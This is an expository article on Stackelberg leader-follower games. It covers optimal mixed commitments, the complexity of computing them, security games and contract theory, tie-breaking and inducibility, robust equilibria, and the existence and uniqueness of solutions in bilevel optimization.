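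An inspector who leads can start from the response it wants, which is no cheating. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the other player's expected payoff from cheating is 1 − 10p, so deterring it requires p to be at least 1/10. The inspector does best with the lowest such probability, 1/10. It then inspects as often as in the Nash equilibrium, but the other player doesn't cheat, so the inspector's expected payoff rises to −0.1. Inducing cheating would give the inspector at most −9.6. Inversion here matches how people would naturally describe the task, which is to decide what to deter and then find the least enforcement that deters it.

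### Merging the programs

Conitzer and Korzhyk showed that a single linear program can replace the separate ones. Its variables are the probabilities of whole outcomes, such as U together with R. A solution can be read as a more elaborate commitment in which the leader draws an outcome at random, tells the follower which action to take, and plays its own part of the outcome. The constraints ensure that the follower, having heard the recommendation, can't do better by choosing another action.

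In a two-player game, the extra freedom does not raise the leader's best achievable payoff. Suppose the leader sometimes recommends L and sometimes R. One of these recommendations gives the leader an expected payoff at least as high as the other does. The leader can make that recommendation every time, mixing its own actions in the same proportions it already used with that recommendation. The follower faces the same odds as before when it hears the recommendation, so it still obeys, and the leader does at least as well.

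This argument fails with two or more followers, because different followers can receive different information. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge chooses between two open locations. A lion chooses between those and a hiding place, and wants only to avoid people. A photographer would like to find the lion but prefers staying home to going out and missing it. The manager's payoff is 2 if the lion is at the same location, 1 if it is at the other open location, and 0 if it hides.

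The manager's best plan is to choose one of the two locations by coin flip and tell the lion to go to the other. The photographer doesn't know how the coin landed, so going out is no better than staying home. The lion meets nobody, and the manager gets 1 for certain. A manager who can only announce a mixed strategy gets at most 0.5. The lion hides if the manager might be at either location. If the manager is certain to be at one, the lion can use the other at most half the time, because the photographer would come looking for it if it went there more often.

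Conitzer and Korzhyk found that the merged program was usually much faster than the separate ones on two-player games with 50 actions per player. The only exception among the types of games they tried was random zero-sum games. Early tests suggested that the separate programs may do better in larger games, perhaps because they need less memory.

### How hard the problem is to compute

If the follower has n actions, the leader solves n linear programs, each with m probabilities and about n constraints. A linear program can be solved in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, so the leader's whole problem can be too. When Conitzer and Sandholm published the method, nobody knew a comparably fast way to find a Nash equilibrium for the same table. Commitment makes the computation easier because the leader's strategy no longer has to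 be a best response to the follower's.

This result requires a single follower whose payoffs the leader knows. If the follower may instead be one of several types with different payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is, the leader must choose one commitment to use against all of them. The two steps still work, but the leader has to pick a target response for every type at once, because each type may respond differently. With ten types and five actions, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million linear programs, and each additional type multiplies that number by five.

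Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this version is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it in general unless P = NP. But Kroer notes that the linear programs extend easily when the leader has several types and the follower has only one.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and people still solve useful instances. In 2008 Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues put the choice of each follower type's response into a single program with integer variables, which ran much faster than listing every combination of responses.

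When there are several followers, they play a game among themselves once the leader has committed, and that game may have many Nash equilibria. Even finding the one that is best for the leader is NP-hard. The leader can avoid this problem if it can send private recommendations like the refuge manager's, because the merged linear program then extends to any number of followers and stays polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

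The table can be too large to write down. In a security game, a defender assigns patrols to targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks one target to attack. With ten identical patrols and a hundred targets, the leader has about 17 trillion possible assignments to choose from. But the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a patrol covers it. Kroer describes a program whose variables are the coverage probabilities of the individual targets, a hundred numbers in this case. For each target, the program finds the best coverage for the defender that makes that target the attacker's best choice. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that the defender can turn the resulting probabilities into a lottery over patrol assignments.

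This approach works when each patrol covers one target. If a patrol covers several, as when an air marshal takes an outbound flight and then the return, the coverage probabilities may not correspond to any possible schedule, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Both Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have nevertheless used schedules based on leader-follower methods.

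### The same two steps in contract theory

Economists have been choosing the follower's action first since at least 1983, in work on the principal-agent problem. In this problem, a principal offers a contract and an agent then decides how hard to work. The principal sees the result of the work but not the effort, so it can base pay only on the result. The principal is the leader, and the agent's effort is the follower's action.

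The common approach had been to replace the agent's best response with its first-order condition. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Hart and Grossman (1983) recall that James Mirrlees had shown this to be generally invalid. The condition holds at any effort level where the agent's payoff is flat, which may be a minimum or a peak lower than another one. The shortcut was safe in the duopoly because firm 2's profit has a single peak. Hart and Grossman instead compare the effort the principal wants with every alternative open to the agent.

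Their method, as set out in Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993), first finds C(a), the lowest expected wage bill that makes the agent choose action a. The agent must prefer a to every other action, and accepting the contract to refusing it. The principal then maximises B(a) − C(a), where B(a) is the expected value of what the agent produces. The method has three steps in Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005), which separates finding all the contracts that induce an action (the action's inverse response set) from finding the cheapest of them.

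Suppose a success is worth 10 to the principal and a failure nothing. The agent cares only about its expected pay minus the cost of effort, and it earns nothing if it refuses the job. Pay cannot be negative, so the principal pays t for a success and nothing for a failure.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to agent | Values of t that induce it | Lowest expected pay | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
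| Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.9 | none | – | – |
| High | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 or more | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The principal should pay 2 for a success and get high effort. It cannot get medium effort at any price, because the agent prefers medium to low effort only if t is at least 3, and prefers medium to high only if t is at most 1. Paying for failure as well wouldn't help, because only the difference between the two payments affects the agent's effort. When no payment can induce an action, Stole sets C(a) to infinity, so the second step never selects that action.

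With an agent of this kind, each first step is again a linear program. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) restates the 1983 result in this form, with one program for each of the agent's actions. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) caps each payment, which only adds more linear constraints. In the example, a cap below 2 would make high effort impossible to induce too.

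In Hart and Grossman's model, the agent may dislike risk. Its satisfaction then rises less than proportionally with its wage, and the set of wage schedules that induce a given effort can be non-convex, which makes the problem harder. Hart and Grossman avoid this difficulty by having the principal choose how much satisfaction the agent's pay provides after each result, then working out the wages. The agent's constraints are linear in these satisfaction levels, and the wage bill is a convex function of them, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

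A leader might also commit to both a strategy and payments that depend on the outcome. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends Conitzer and Sandholm's complexity analysis to such leaders. In the game with U and D, payments would not improve on the leader's 2.5, even if it could transfer its payoff to the follower one for one. If the leader committed to U and promised the follower an extra 1 for playing R, it would get only 2. Payments don't help here because each 1 the leader pays makes R more attractive relative to L by 1, while each 1 it gives up by shifting probability to D makes R more attractive by 2.

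## What happens when the follower is indifferent

In the game with U and D, the leader does best by committing to play D with probability one half, which leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. The leader then gets 2.5 if the follower plays R, but only 0.5 if it plays L. The other optimal mixtures so far also depend on how the follower breaks a tie. When the follower also had the option M, the leader played D with probability 0.4, which gives the follower the same payoff from L and M. The inspector inspected with probability 1/10, which gives the follower zero whether or not it cheats.

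### Why the best mixture is usually a tie

Within one inverse response set, the leader's payoff is a weighted sum of its probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set. If the leader has m actions, at least m − 1 of the inequalities that define the set hold with equality at a corner. Some of these equalities may come from actions with probability zero. But a mixture that uses at least two actions has at most m − 2 zeros, so at least one equality must come from a comparison between two follower actions, which means the follower is indifferent between them. The leader can avoid this indifference only if its best commitment is a pure strategy, or if its payoff is constant along a whole edge or face of the set.

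The duopoly had no such ties, because firm 2's profit has a single peak for every output below 12. Ties are common in security games. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that good algorithms avoid giving any target too much or too little protection, which usually leaves the attacker with several equally attractive targets.

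### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

The leader therefore needs an assumption about how the follower breaks ties. The optimistic solution assumes that the follower chooses the best response that suits the leader most, and the pessimistic solution assumes the opposite:

optimistic value = max over x of [ max over y in R(x) of u1(x, y) ]

pessimistic value = sup over x of [ min over y in R(x) of u1(x, y) ]

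Many authors call the optimistic solution the strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the pessimistic solution the weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The Stackelberg point, as defined earlier, is the optimistic solution. The pessimistic value needs a supremum (the smallest number that no commitment can exceed) because the leader may approach it without reaching it. In the game with U and D, a pessimistic leader's payoff approaches 2.5 as the leader lowers the probability of D toward one half, but is only 0.5 at exactly one half.

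The optimistic assumption that an indifferent follower will choose the action the leader prefers is easiest to defend with a single follower. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that one such follower might do this, since it loses nothing by doing so. Several followers, however, may have to settle on one of many equilibria that give them different payoffs, and the leader's favourite may be bad for all of them. An attacker who is indifferent between two airports also seems unlikely to choose the one the defender would prefer.

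*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a compromise in which the leader weights the optimistic case by a probability θ that the follower cooperates. If the leader plays D with probability one half, which makes the follower exactly indifferent, it expects 0.5 + 2θ. Playing D with probability 0.51 gives it 2.49 without any cooperation, so the exact tie is better only if θ is above 0.995.

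### Why an indifferent inspectee complies

Another argument for the favourable response doesn't rely on goodwill. In the inspection game, which von Stengel and Zamir also analyse, the inspector's optimal payoff of −0.1 depends on the inspectee complying when indifferent. Subgame perfection seems at first to allow any response in that case.

Suppose the inspectee plans to cheat with probability c > 0 when the inspection probability is exactly 1/10. The inspector gets −9.6 if the inspectee cheats and −0.1 if it complies, so the inspector's expected payoff is −0.1 − 9.5c. If the inspector inspected with probability 1/10 + ε instead, the inspectee would strictly prefer to comply, and the inspector would get −0.1 − ε, which is better whenever ε is smaller than 9.5c. But a smaller positive ε would always be better still, so the inspector would have no best commitment, and an equilibrium requires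 one. Therefore, c = 0 in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and the inspectee complies for certain.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) applies the same reasoning to the game with U and D. In that game's unique subgame perfect equilibrium, the follower plays R when indifferent.

The argument depends on the leader being able to adjust its probabilities as finely as it likes. If the inspector could only choose whole percentages, there would be another equilibrium in which the inspectee cheats when the probability of inspection is 10 per cent, so the inspector chooses 11 per cent and gets −0.11 instead of −0.10. The argument therefore establishes that the inspector can get almost −0.1 however the inspectee breaks ties. Assuming that the inspectee complies at exactly 1/10 is a convenient way to write that down.

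### Responses that the leader cannot induce

This works because compliance is an inducible response, meaning that the leader can make it the only best response by changing its commitment slightly. In a finite game with ordinary expected payoffs, a response y that is tied for best at a commitment x is inducible if y is the only best response to some other commitment x′, however far x′ is from x. The leader can mix the two, putting nearly all the weight on x. The follower's payoffs are then weighted averages of its payoffs at x and x′, so y is strictly best. For the inspector, x′ can be "always inspect".

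Some best responses fail this test. Von Stengel and Zamir give a game in which the leader's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 5 to 9. The game with L, M and R has the same range if M pays the follower exactly 0.5 and the leader's payoffs are as follows:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 5, 1 | 9, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 9, 0.5 | 5, 1 |

M is a best response only when the leader plays D with probability one half, and there it ties with L and R. Any other probability makes L or R strictly better, so the leader cannot induce M.

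If the leader commits to one half, she gets 9 if the follower plays M and 4 if the follower plays L or R. She can get 5 for certain by committing to U or D. Suppose the follower responds to one half by playing M with probability s and L otherwise, which gives the leader 4 + 5s on average. If s is at least 0.2, this is at least 5, so one half is an optimal commitment. If s is lower, the leader commits to U instead. Each of these plans is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, and together they give the leader every payoff from 5 to 9. The argument from the inspection game can't rule out the equilibria that give the leader less than 9, because no nearby commitment gives her close to 9.

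Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the lowest and highest of these leader payoffs are equal in generic games. If a game's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting an exception is zero. In a generic game, every follower action that is ever a best response is the only best response to some leader strategy, and is therefore inducible.

The example shows that a small change in the follower's payoff can remove an exception. If M gave the follower 0.501, M would be the only best response for probabilities of D between 0.499 and 0.501, and the leader would get 9 however the follower broke ties. If M gave 0.499, it would never be a best response, and the leader would get 5. Either way, the range shrinks to a single number, but a leader who can't tell 0.499 from 0.501 still doesn't know which number to expect.

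The structure of a real application can also produce special payoffs. In a security game, for example, many patrol assignments lead to the same payoffs, so the full payoff table repeats a few numbers. Guo and colleagues describe a defender with one patrol and four targets. If the patrol can visit any single target, then in the optimistic solution the defender covers the second target with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 4/15. The attacker is then indifferent among all four targets, and the defender can induce an attack on the second by moving a little coverage from it to the others.

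Suppose the patrol has to follow one of four fixed schedules. In the optimistic solution, the defender uses three of them with probability 1/3 each and gets −1/3 if the attacker again chooses the second target. This time no nearby commitment makes the attacker strictly prefer that target. If the defender uses the first schedule a little less, the attacker chooses the first target, and any other small change leads it to choose the third or fourth. The best payoff the defender can induce with a small change is about −2/3. The defender would do better to start from a different mixture, half on the first schedule and half on the fourth, where a small adjustment guarantees a payoff of almost −1/2.

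So optimism can lead a defender to choose the wrong schedule as well as to forecast too good a result. Guo and colleagues add that a defender who relies on the forecast may buy too few patrols, or the wrong kind. The systems for Los Angeles airport and the Air Marshals had both used the optimistic solution.

One remedy, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, maximises what the defender can guarantee by small adjustments to its strategy, and it always exists. Finding it takes little extra work, because the defender can use the same methods as before and ignore targets it cannot induce the attacker to choose. The exception is a group of targets that always give the attacker equal payoffs. No commitment can make the attacker prefer one of these to another, so the defender treats them as one target and assumes the attacker will pick the one worst for the defender.

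### Why the best mixed commitment is still fragile

The generic result is the usual justification for optimism. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, June 2026) shows that an optimistic solution can still be unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader less. If both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

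The proof builds on the corner argument. A unique optimum that isn't pure must be a corner shared by the inverse response sets of at least two follower actions, and it is stable only if all the tied actions give the leader the same payoff. Bulinski and colleagues work this out for the follower payoffs of the game with U and D, with leader payoffs a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The follower is indifferent when the leader plays each row with probability one half, which gives the leader (a + c)/2 from the left column and (b + d)/2 from the right. If the leader's payoffs are independent random numbers, these two values are equal with probability zero. A pure commitment is safer because it leaves the follower indifferent only if two of the follower's payoffs in that row are equal, which also has probability zero.

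This may look like a contradiction of von Stengel and Zamir, but their result compares the best payoffs that an optimistic and a pessimistic leader can obtain or approach, over all commitments. Instability concerns what happens at one particular commitment. The game with U and D satisfies both:

| Probability of D | Leader's payoff if follower plays R | Leader's payoff if follower plays L | Follower's loss from playing L |
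|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.501 | 2.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Even if the follower might break ties against it, the leader can get a payoff as close to 2.5 as it likes, so the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal. At exactly one half, the follower's other best response lowers the leader's payoff by 2.

Bulinski and colleagues also ask how large this loss is likely to be. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's uniformly between −W and W. The probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and the loss is at most g is no more than g/W times a constant that depends only on the number of actions. A mixed optimal commitment is therefore unlikely to come with a loss that is negligible relative to W. Losses may still not usually be large, because the optimal commitment may be pure.

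Zero-sum games are an exception, because how the follower breaks ties does not affect the leader's payoff. One player's gain is the other's loss, so when the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too. In matching pennies, for example, a leader who commits to mixing heads and tails equally gets the same expected payoff whichever side the follower chooses.

Pure commitments can be unstable too if the follower's payoffs aren't random. This happens naturally when the follower only cares whether its payoff reaches some threshold, so that outcomes it would otherwise rank become equally good. Bulinski and colleagues use such followers to disprove an earlier conjecture that this change never lowers the leader's optimistic payoff. Their counterexample has this form:

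| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, the leader can play each row with probability one half and get 3, because the follower is just willing to play Right. If the follower counts any payoff of at least 1 as a success, Left always succeeds, and Right succeeds only against Bottom. The follower is then willing to play Right only if the leader commits to playing Bottom with certainty. Left also succeeds in that case, so the leader gets 2 if the follower breaks the tie by choosing Right, and 1 otherwise. The conjecture does hold whenever the leader has an optimal pure commitment in the original game.

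### Stepping inside the region

The table for U and D suggests that the leader can avoid the follower's indifference by committing slightly inside the region where R is the follower's best response. Each 0.01 of extra probability on D lowers the leader's payoff by 0.01 and increases the follower's loss from playing L by 0.02. If the follower never makes a mistake, any step, however small, is enough. Bulinski and colleagues warn against steps that are too small, because a follower who plays L by accident or out of spite might lose only 0.002 but would still lower the leader's payoff by 2. The leader therefore has to choose the step according to how large a mistake it wants to allow for.

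Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, turn this decision into a solution concept. The leader picks a tolerance δ and assumes that the follower may take any action whose payoff is within δ of the best available. It then chooses the commitment that does best against the worst of these actions. The follower's mistake could come from misjudging the probabilities or from poor calculation, or the leader could be wrong about the follower's payoffs. The leader doesn't have to know which. (The definition leaves out actions that are worse by exactly δ, which ensures that the leader always has a best commitment.)

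With δ = 0.1 in the game with U and D, the leader needs R to be better than L for the follower by 0.1, so it plays D with probability 0.55 and gets 2.45. In general, for δ up to 1, it plays D with probability (1 + δ)/2 and gets 2.5 − δ/2. At δ = 1, it has to play D for certain and gets 2. When δ is greater than 1, no commitment rules out L, so the leader's best option is to play U and expect L, which gives it 1.

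Gan and colleagues show that this pattern is general. They define the inducibility gap of a game as the largest number Δ such that the leader can make any follower action better than all the others by at least Δ. In this game, Δ is 1. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a leader who allows for mistakes of up to δ, where δ is smaller than Δ, gives up at most δ/Δ compared with the optimistic solution. The leader does this by putting weight 1 − δ/Δ on the optimistic commitment and δ/Δ on a commitment that makes the desired response better than the others by Δ. Here that means weight 0.9 on the half-and-half mixture and 0.1 on D, which gives 0.55 again. For tolerances of Δ or more, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly, as it does here at 1.

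The leader may do better than stepping inside one region by tolerating a near-best response that hardly hurts it and moving away from one that would hurt it more. Gan and colleagues construct a game with payoffs from 0 to 1 in which the robust commitment is at least 0.25 better than both the optimistic commitment and the most cautious one, which assumes that the follower might do anything. The leader also can no longer ignore follower actions that are never best responses. If M gives the follower a payoff of 0.4 in the original game with L, M and R, it is never a best response, but it can still be within δ of one.

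This flexibility makes the problem harder to solve. The leader must consider which sets of follower actions could be near-best at the same time, and n actions have 2ⁿ subsets. Gan and colleagues prove that even finding a close approximation is NP-hard in general, although listing the subsets is practical when the follower has few actions. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) presents a related method for problems in which the leader's constraints depend on the follower's choice. The method requires those constraints to hold for every near-best choice. Its basic form still evaluates the leader's objective optimistically, so it protects the leader from an infeasible plan but not from a lower payoff than expected.

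### Followers and leaders who dislike risk

In the games covered so far, the leader has never needed the follower to randomise. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies games in which the leader can need this. The payoffs depend on a state of the world that neither player knows when choosing, and each player cares about risk as well as their average payoff. A mixed response can then act as a hedge.

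Since the follower may now strictly prefer to randomise, inducibility needs a broader definition. A response is inducible if it is the only best response to the leader's commitment, or if arbitrarily small changes to that commitment can produce a single best response arbitrarily close to the desired one. Sinha gives two counterexamples in which the optimistic solution fails this test. Both have two equally likely states and a follower who chooses between actions a and b. The leader receives 1 if the follower plays a in one state or b in the other, and nothing otherwise. If the follower plays a with probability q, the leader expects q in one state and 1 − q in the other. A leader who dislikes risk therefore wants q to be one half, which makes the two expected payoffs equal.

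In one counterexample, each player values an outcome at its average payoff minus the average shortfall below that average. When the leader plays its two actions with equal probability, a gives the follower ¾ in one state and ¼ in the other, while b always gives ⅜. The average for a is ½ and the average shortfall is ⅛, so the follower also values a at ⅜ and is indifferent between a, b and every mixture of the two. In the optimistic solution, the follower mixes a and b equally (q = ½), which the leader values at ½. But if the leader changes its probabilities at all, the follower strictly prefers either a or b, and the leader's value falls to ¼.

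Unlike in the game with a range from 5 to 9, a coincidence in the payoffs can't explain the tie here. Small changes to the payoffs would move the tie slightly, but the follower's value would still be linear in q over almost the whole range. Its unique best responses would still be at or near the ends, so no small step would give the leader the even mixture it wants.

The other counterexample uses entropic utility, which assigns a random payoff X the value −(1/θ) × log E[e^(−θX)] and gives bad outcomes more weight as θ rises. The follower has the same payoffs as in the game with U and D, and they are the same in both states. The follower therefore has no risk from the state to hedge against, so it again chooses a pure action everywhere except at the tie.

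Sinha then gives two conditions that together restore inducibility. First, the follower must strictly gain by averaging two random payoffs unless they differ only by a constant. Second, roughly, the payoffs of the tied actions must vary across the states differently enough that no two mixtures of them produce the same payoff in every state. The follower then has exactly one best response to every commitment, and this response changes continuously as the leader adjusts its probabilities. Entropic utility always meets the first condition, and its counterexample violates only the second, because a and b give the same payoff in every state at the tie. The shortfall measure and conditional value at risk, a common measure in finance based only on the worst outcomes, both fail the first condition.

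## When the leader's problem has a solution, and only one

In the game with U and D, a pessimistic leader can get a payoff as close to 2.5 as it likes but has no best commitment. So a well-defined leader's problem may have no solution. Even when it has one, the follower may have several best responses to some commitments, the leader may have several optimal commitments, and a commitment may satisfy the first-order condition without being optimal. These problems need separate treatment because a condition that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others.

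### Why an optimistic solution exists

An optimistic solution exists whenever both payoffs are continuous and both action sets are compact. (A set of numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary.) The proof has three steps:

1. A continuous function reaches its maximum on a compact set, so the follower has a best response to every leader action.
2. The set of pairs in which the follower best-responds is closed. To see this, take a sequence of such pairs (xₙ, yₙ) that converges to some pair (x, y). For any alternative y′, u2(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ u2(xₙ, y′). Both sides change continuously, so u2(x, y) ≥ u2(x, y′) in the limit. This holds for every y′, so y belongs to R(x).
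3. A closed part of a compact set is also compact, so the leader's payoff reaches its maximum on these pairs.

The argument can fail if either compactness or continuity is missing. If firm 1 had to make strictly less than 6 units, its profit would keep rising as its output approached 6, so it would have no best output. If the firms set prices instead and the cheaper one served the whole market, firm 2 would want to undercut firm 1 by the smallest possible amount, which doesn't exist.

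*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) proves a more general version in which the leader also affects which actions the follower can take. Step 2 then needs a further condition, because y′ may be available to the follower at x but not at any xₙ. Suppose a leader can build a fence of height x, between 0 and 1, at a cost of x. Any fence keeps the follower out. With no fence (x = 0), the follower enters and the leader loses 1. A lower fence is always better than a higher one, but no fence is as bad as the highest, so the leader has no best height. This cannot happen if the follower's options are fixed, or if linear constraints define a bounded set of possible pairs of actions.

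### Why a pessimistic solution may not exist

Suppose the leader chooses a number x and the follower chooses a number y, both between 0 and 1. The follower's payoff is xy, and the leader's is y − x. If x is positive, the follower's only best response is y = 1, which gives the leader 1 − x. If x is zero, the follower's payoff is 0 for every y, so a pessimistic leader expects y = 0 and a payoff of 0.

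| Leader's x | Follower's best responses | Leader's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |

The leader can approach 1 but never reach it. An optimistic leader would choose x = 0, expect y = 1 and get 1.

Both payoffs here are continuous and both action sets are compact, so the first two steps of the proof still work. But a pessimistic leader maximises its worst-case payoff w(x), the lowest value of u1(x, y) for y in R(x), rather than u1 over all the pairs in which the follower best-responds, and w(x) can drop suddenly. At x = 0 the set of best responses expands from the single action 1 to the whole range, and the new responses are worse for the leader.

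A pessimistic solution exists if w(x) is never lower than the values w approaches near x. *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations* (2026) calls this the standard sufficient condition. The condition holds if every best response to x is a limit of best responses to nearby actions, however the leader's action approaches x. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) presents essentially the same counterexample in terms of costs, and shows that a solution exists when the response set has this property.

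Salas also proves that a solution exists for one useful class of games. In these games, the follower's payoff is linear in its own action, and the leader influences the follower only through linear constraints on that action. The counterexample is outside this class because its leader also changes the follower's payoff.

The same failure can occur in the duopoly. Suppose firm 2 must pay a fixed cost of 4 to produce anything. Its best profit before that cost is ((12 − q1)/2)². This equals 4 when firm 1 makes 8 units, so firm 2 is then indifferent between making 2 units and making none. An optimistic firm 1 produces 8, has the market to itself and earns 32. A pessimistic firm 1 expects only 16 from 8 units but almost 32 from slightly more than 8, so it has no best output. If it could make only whole units, it would choose 9 and earn 27. A pessimistic leader with finitely many actions, and no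 option to randomise, always has a best action.

### Guaranteed payoffs

*Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization* (Caruso, Lignola and Morgan, 2019) traces the pessimistic problem to the control theorist George Leitmann. In *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978), Leitmann wanted to extend the leader's problem to followers with several best responses. His generalized Stackelberg strategy guarantees the leader an upper limit on its cost, whichever best response the follower picks. He also applied the idea to games with one leader and many followers.

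In the counterexample, no commitment guarantees the leader the supremum of 1, but committing to x = 0.01 guarantees 0.99.

A different approach is to let the follower choose any action whose payoff is within ε of its best, as in the robust solutions of Gan and colleagues. Salas works out the enlarged response set for the follower in the counterexample. If x is greater than ε, the set runs from 1 − ε/x to 1, and otherwise it contains every action. It therefore grows gradually as x falls, instead of jumping at zero. For x above ε, the leader's worst-case payoff is

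1 − ε/x − x,

which peaks at x = √ε with a value of 1 − 2√ε. If ε is 0.01, the leader commits to 0.1 and gets at least 0.8. If ε is 0.0001, it commits to 0.01 and gets at least 0.98.

As ε shrinks, the leader's guaranteed payoff approaches 1, the value it could not reach in the exact problem. Caruso and colleagues report that the values converge more generally, and that the approximate problems have solutions under mild convexity assumptions. Lignola and Morgan's *Inner Regularizations and Viscosity Solutions for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* uses enlarged response sets to define a substitute for the missing solution. But the commitments in this example converge to x = 0, where the leader is not guaranteed a positive payoff, so in practice the leader has to stop at some small positive x.

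### When the follower has only one best response

If the follower has exactly one best response to every commitment, the optimistic and pessimistic problems are the same. A sufficient condition is that the follower's payoff is strictly concave in its own action, meaning that an average of two different actions always pays more than the average of their payoffs. If y and y′ were both best responses, the action halfway between them would be better than either, which is impossible. (This assumes that the halfway action is available.)

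If payoffs are continuous and action sets are compact, a unique best response R(x) changes continuously with the leader's action x. The leader's payoff u1(x, R(x)) is then continuous, so a best commitment exists. Finite games don't satisfy the strict concavity condition even when the follower can randomise, because the follower's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities.

In quantity competition, strict concavity depends on demand and costs. If the price is p(Q) at total output Q, and firm 2's cost is c(q2), the second derivative of its profit is

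(p′ + q2 × p″) + (p′ − c″).

The assumptions in *On Noncooperative Oligopoly Equilibrium in the Multiple Leader-Follower Game* (Julien, 2016) make the first bracket zero or negative and the second negative. Under the first assumption, more output from rivals never raises firm 2's marginal revenue. The second allows firm 2's marginal cost to fall as the firm produces more, but more slowly than the price.

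In the duopoly, the expression is −2 wherever the price is positive. Once the price reaches zero, firm 2's profit curve is flat, so it isn't concave over the whole range from 0 to 12. It still has a single peak for every q1 below 12, so strict concavity is sufficient but not necessary.

Unique responses also make the leader's solution less sensitive to small errors in the payoffs. In an example from Caruso and colleagues where responses aren't unique, the leader again gets y − x, but the follower's payoff doesn't depend on y. An optimistic leader chooses x = 0 and expects y = 1. If each unit of y lowers the follower's payoff by even 0.001, the follower always chooses y = 0, and the leader's best payoff falls from 1 to 0. When responses are unique and the action sets are compact, small changes in continuous payoffs cannot cause such a jump in the leader's best payoff.

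### One response, two optimal commitments

A unique best response doesn't guarantee a unique optimal commitment. Suppose the leader chooses x between −1 and 1, the follower chooses y, the leader's payoff is y, and the follower's payoff is −(y − x²)². The follower's payoff is strictly concave in y, and its only best response is R(x) = x². The leader therefore gets x², which is highest at both x = −1 and x = 1.

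The leader is indifferent between these two commitments, but the follower may not be. If we add x to the follower's payoff, its response stays the same because it cannot change x, but it now gets 1 if the leader chooses 1 and −1 if the leader chooses −1. The leader's problem doesn't determine which of these payoffs the follower gets.

The leader has a unique optimum if its payoff after substituting the follower's response, u1(x, R(x)), is strictly concave in x over a convex set. In the example, the leader's payoff is linear in y, but it becomes convex after the substitution because R is convex. In the duopoly, the substitution gives q1 × (12 − q1)/2, which is strictly concave. For more general markets, Julien notes that one earlier proof assumed the followers' combined response was convex, which isn't always true.

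Fixed costs can also give the leader two optima in the duopoly. Suppose firm 2 must pay about 0.77 to produce anything, and stays out if it would only break even. Firm 1 can then earn 18 either by making 6 units and letting firm 2 make 3, or by making about 10.24 units, which is just enough to keep firm 2 out. Buyers pay 3 per unit in the first case and about 1.76 in the second.

### When first-order conditions give the wrong answer

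In the game with R(x) = x², the leader can also go wrong by looking for the optimum only where the derivative is zero. The only such point is x = 0, which is the leader's worst commitment. Both optima are at the ends of the leader's range.

A different error can arise from the follower's side, in the contract theorists' shortcut of replacing the follower's maximisation with the condition ∂u2/∂y = 0. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, a paper that had circulated since 1975, set out the objection to this first-order approach. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, analyse his counterexample. Written with payoffs instead of costs, it is:

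u1(x, y) = −(x − 2)² − (y − 1)²

u2(x, y) = x × e^(−(y + 1)²) + e^(−(y − 1)²)

For x near 1 or 2, the follower's payoff has two peaks, one near y = −1 with height about x and one near y = 1 with height about 1. The follower chooses the higher peak, so y is near 1 when x is below 1 and near −1 when x is above 1. The leader would like x = 2 and y = 1, but the best it can do is x = 1, where the follower is indifferent between y = 0.957 and y = −0.957. If the follower chooses 0.957, the leader's payoff is about −1.002.

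The first-order condition for the follower is

x = e^(4y) × (1 − y)/(1 + y).

The best pair for the leader on this curve is roughly x = 1.99 and y = 0.895, where the leader's payoff would be −0.011. But at that x, y = 0.895 is the lower peak of the follower's payoff. The follower gets 1.04 there and 2.01 at y = −0.98, so it chooses y = −0.98 and leaves the leader with about −3.9. A search along the curve wouldn't stop at the true optimum, because the leader's payoff on the curve keeps rising as x passes 1.

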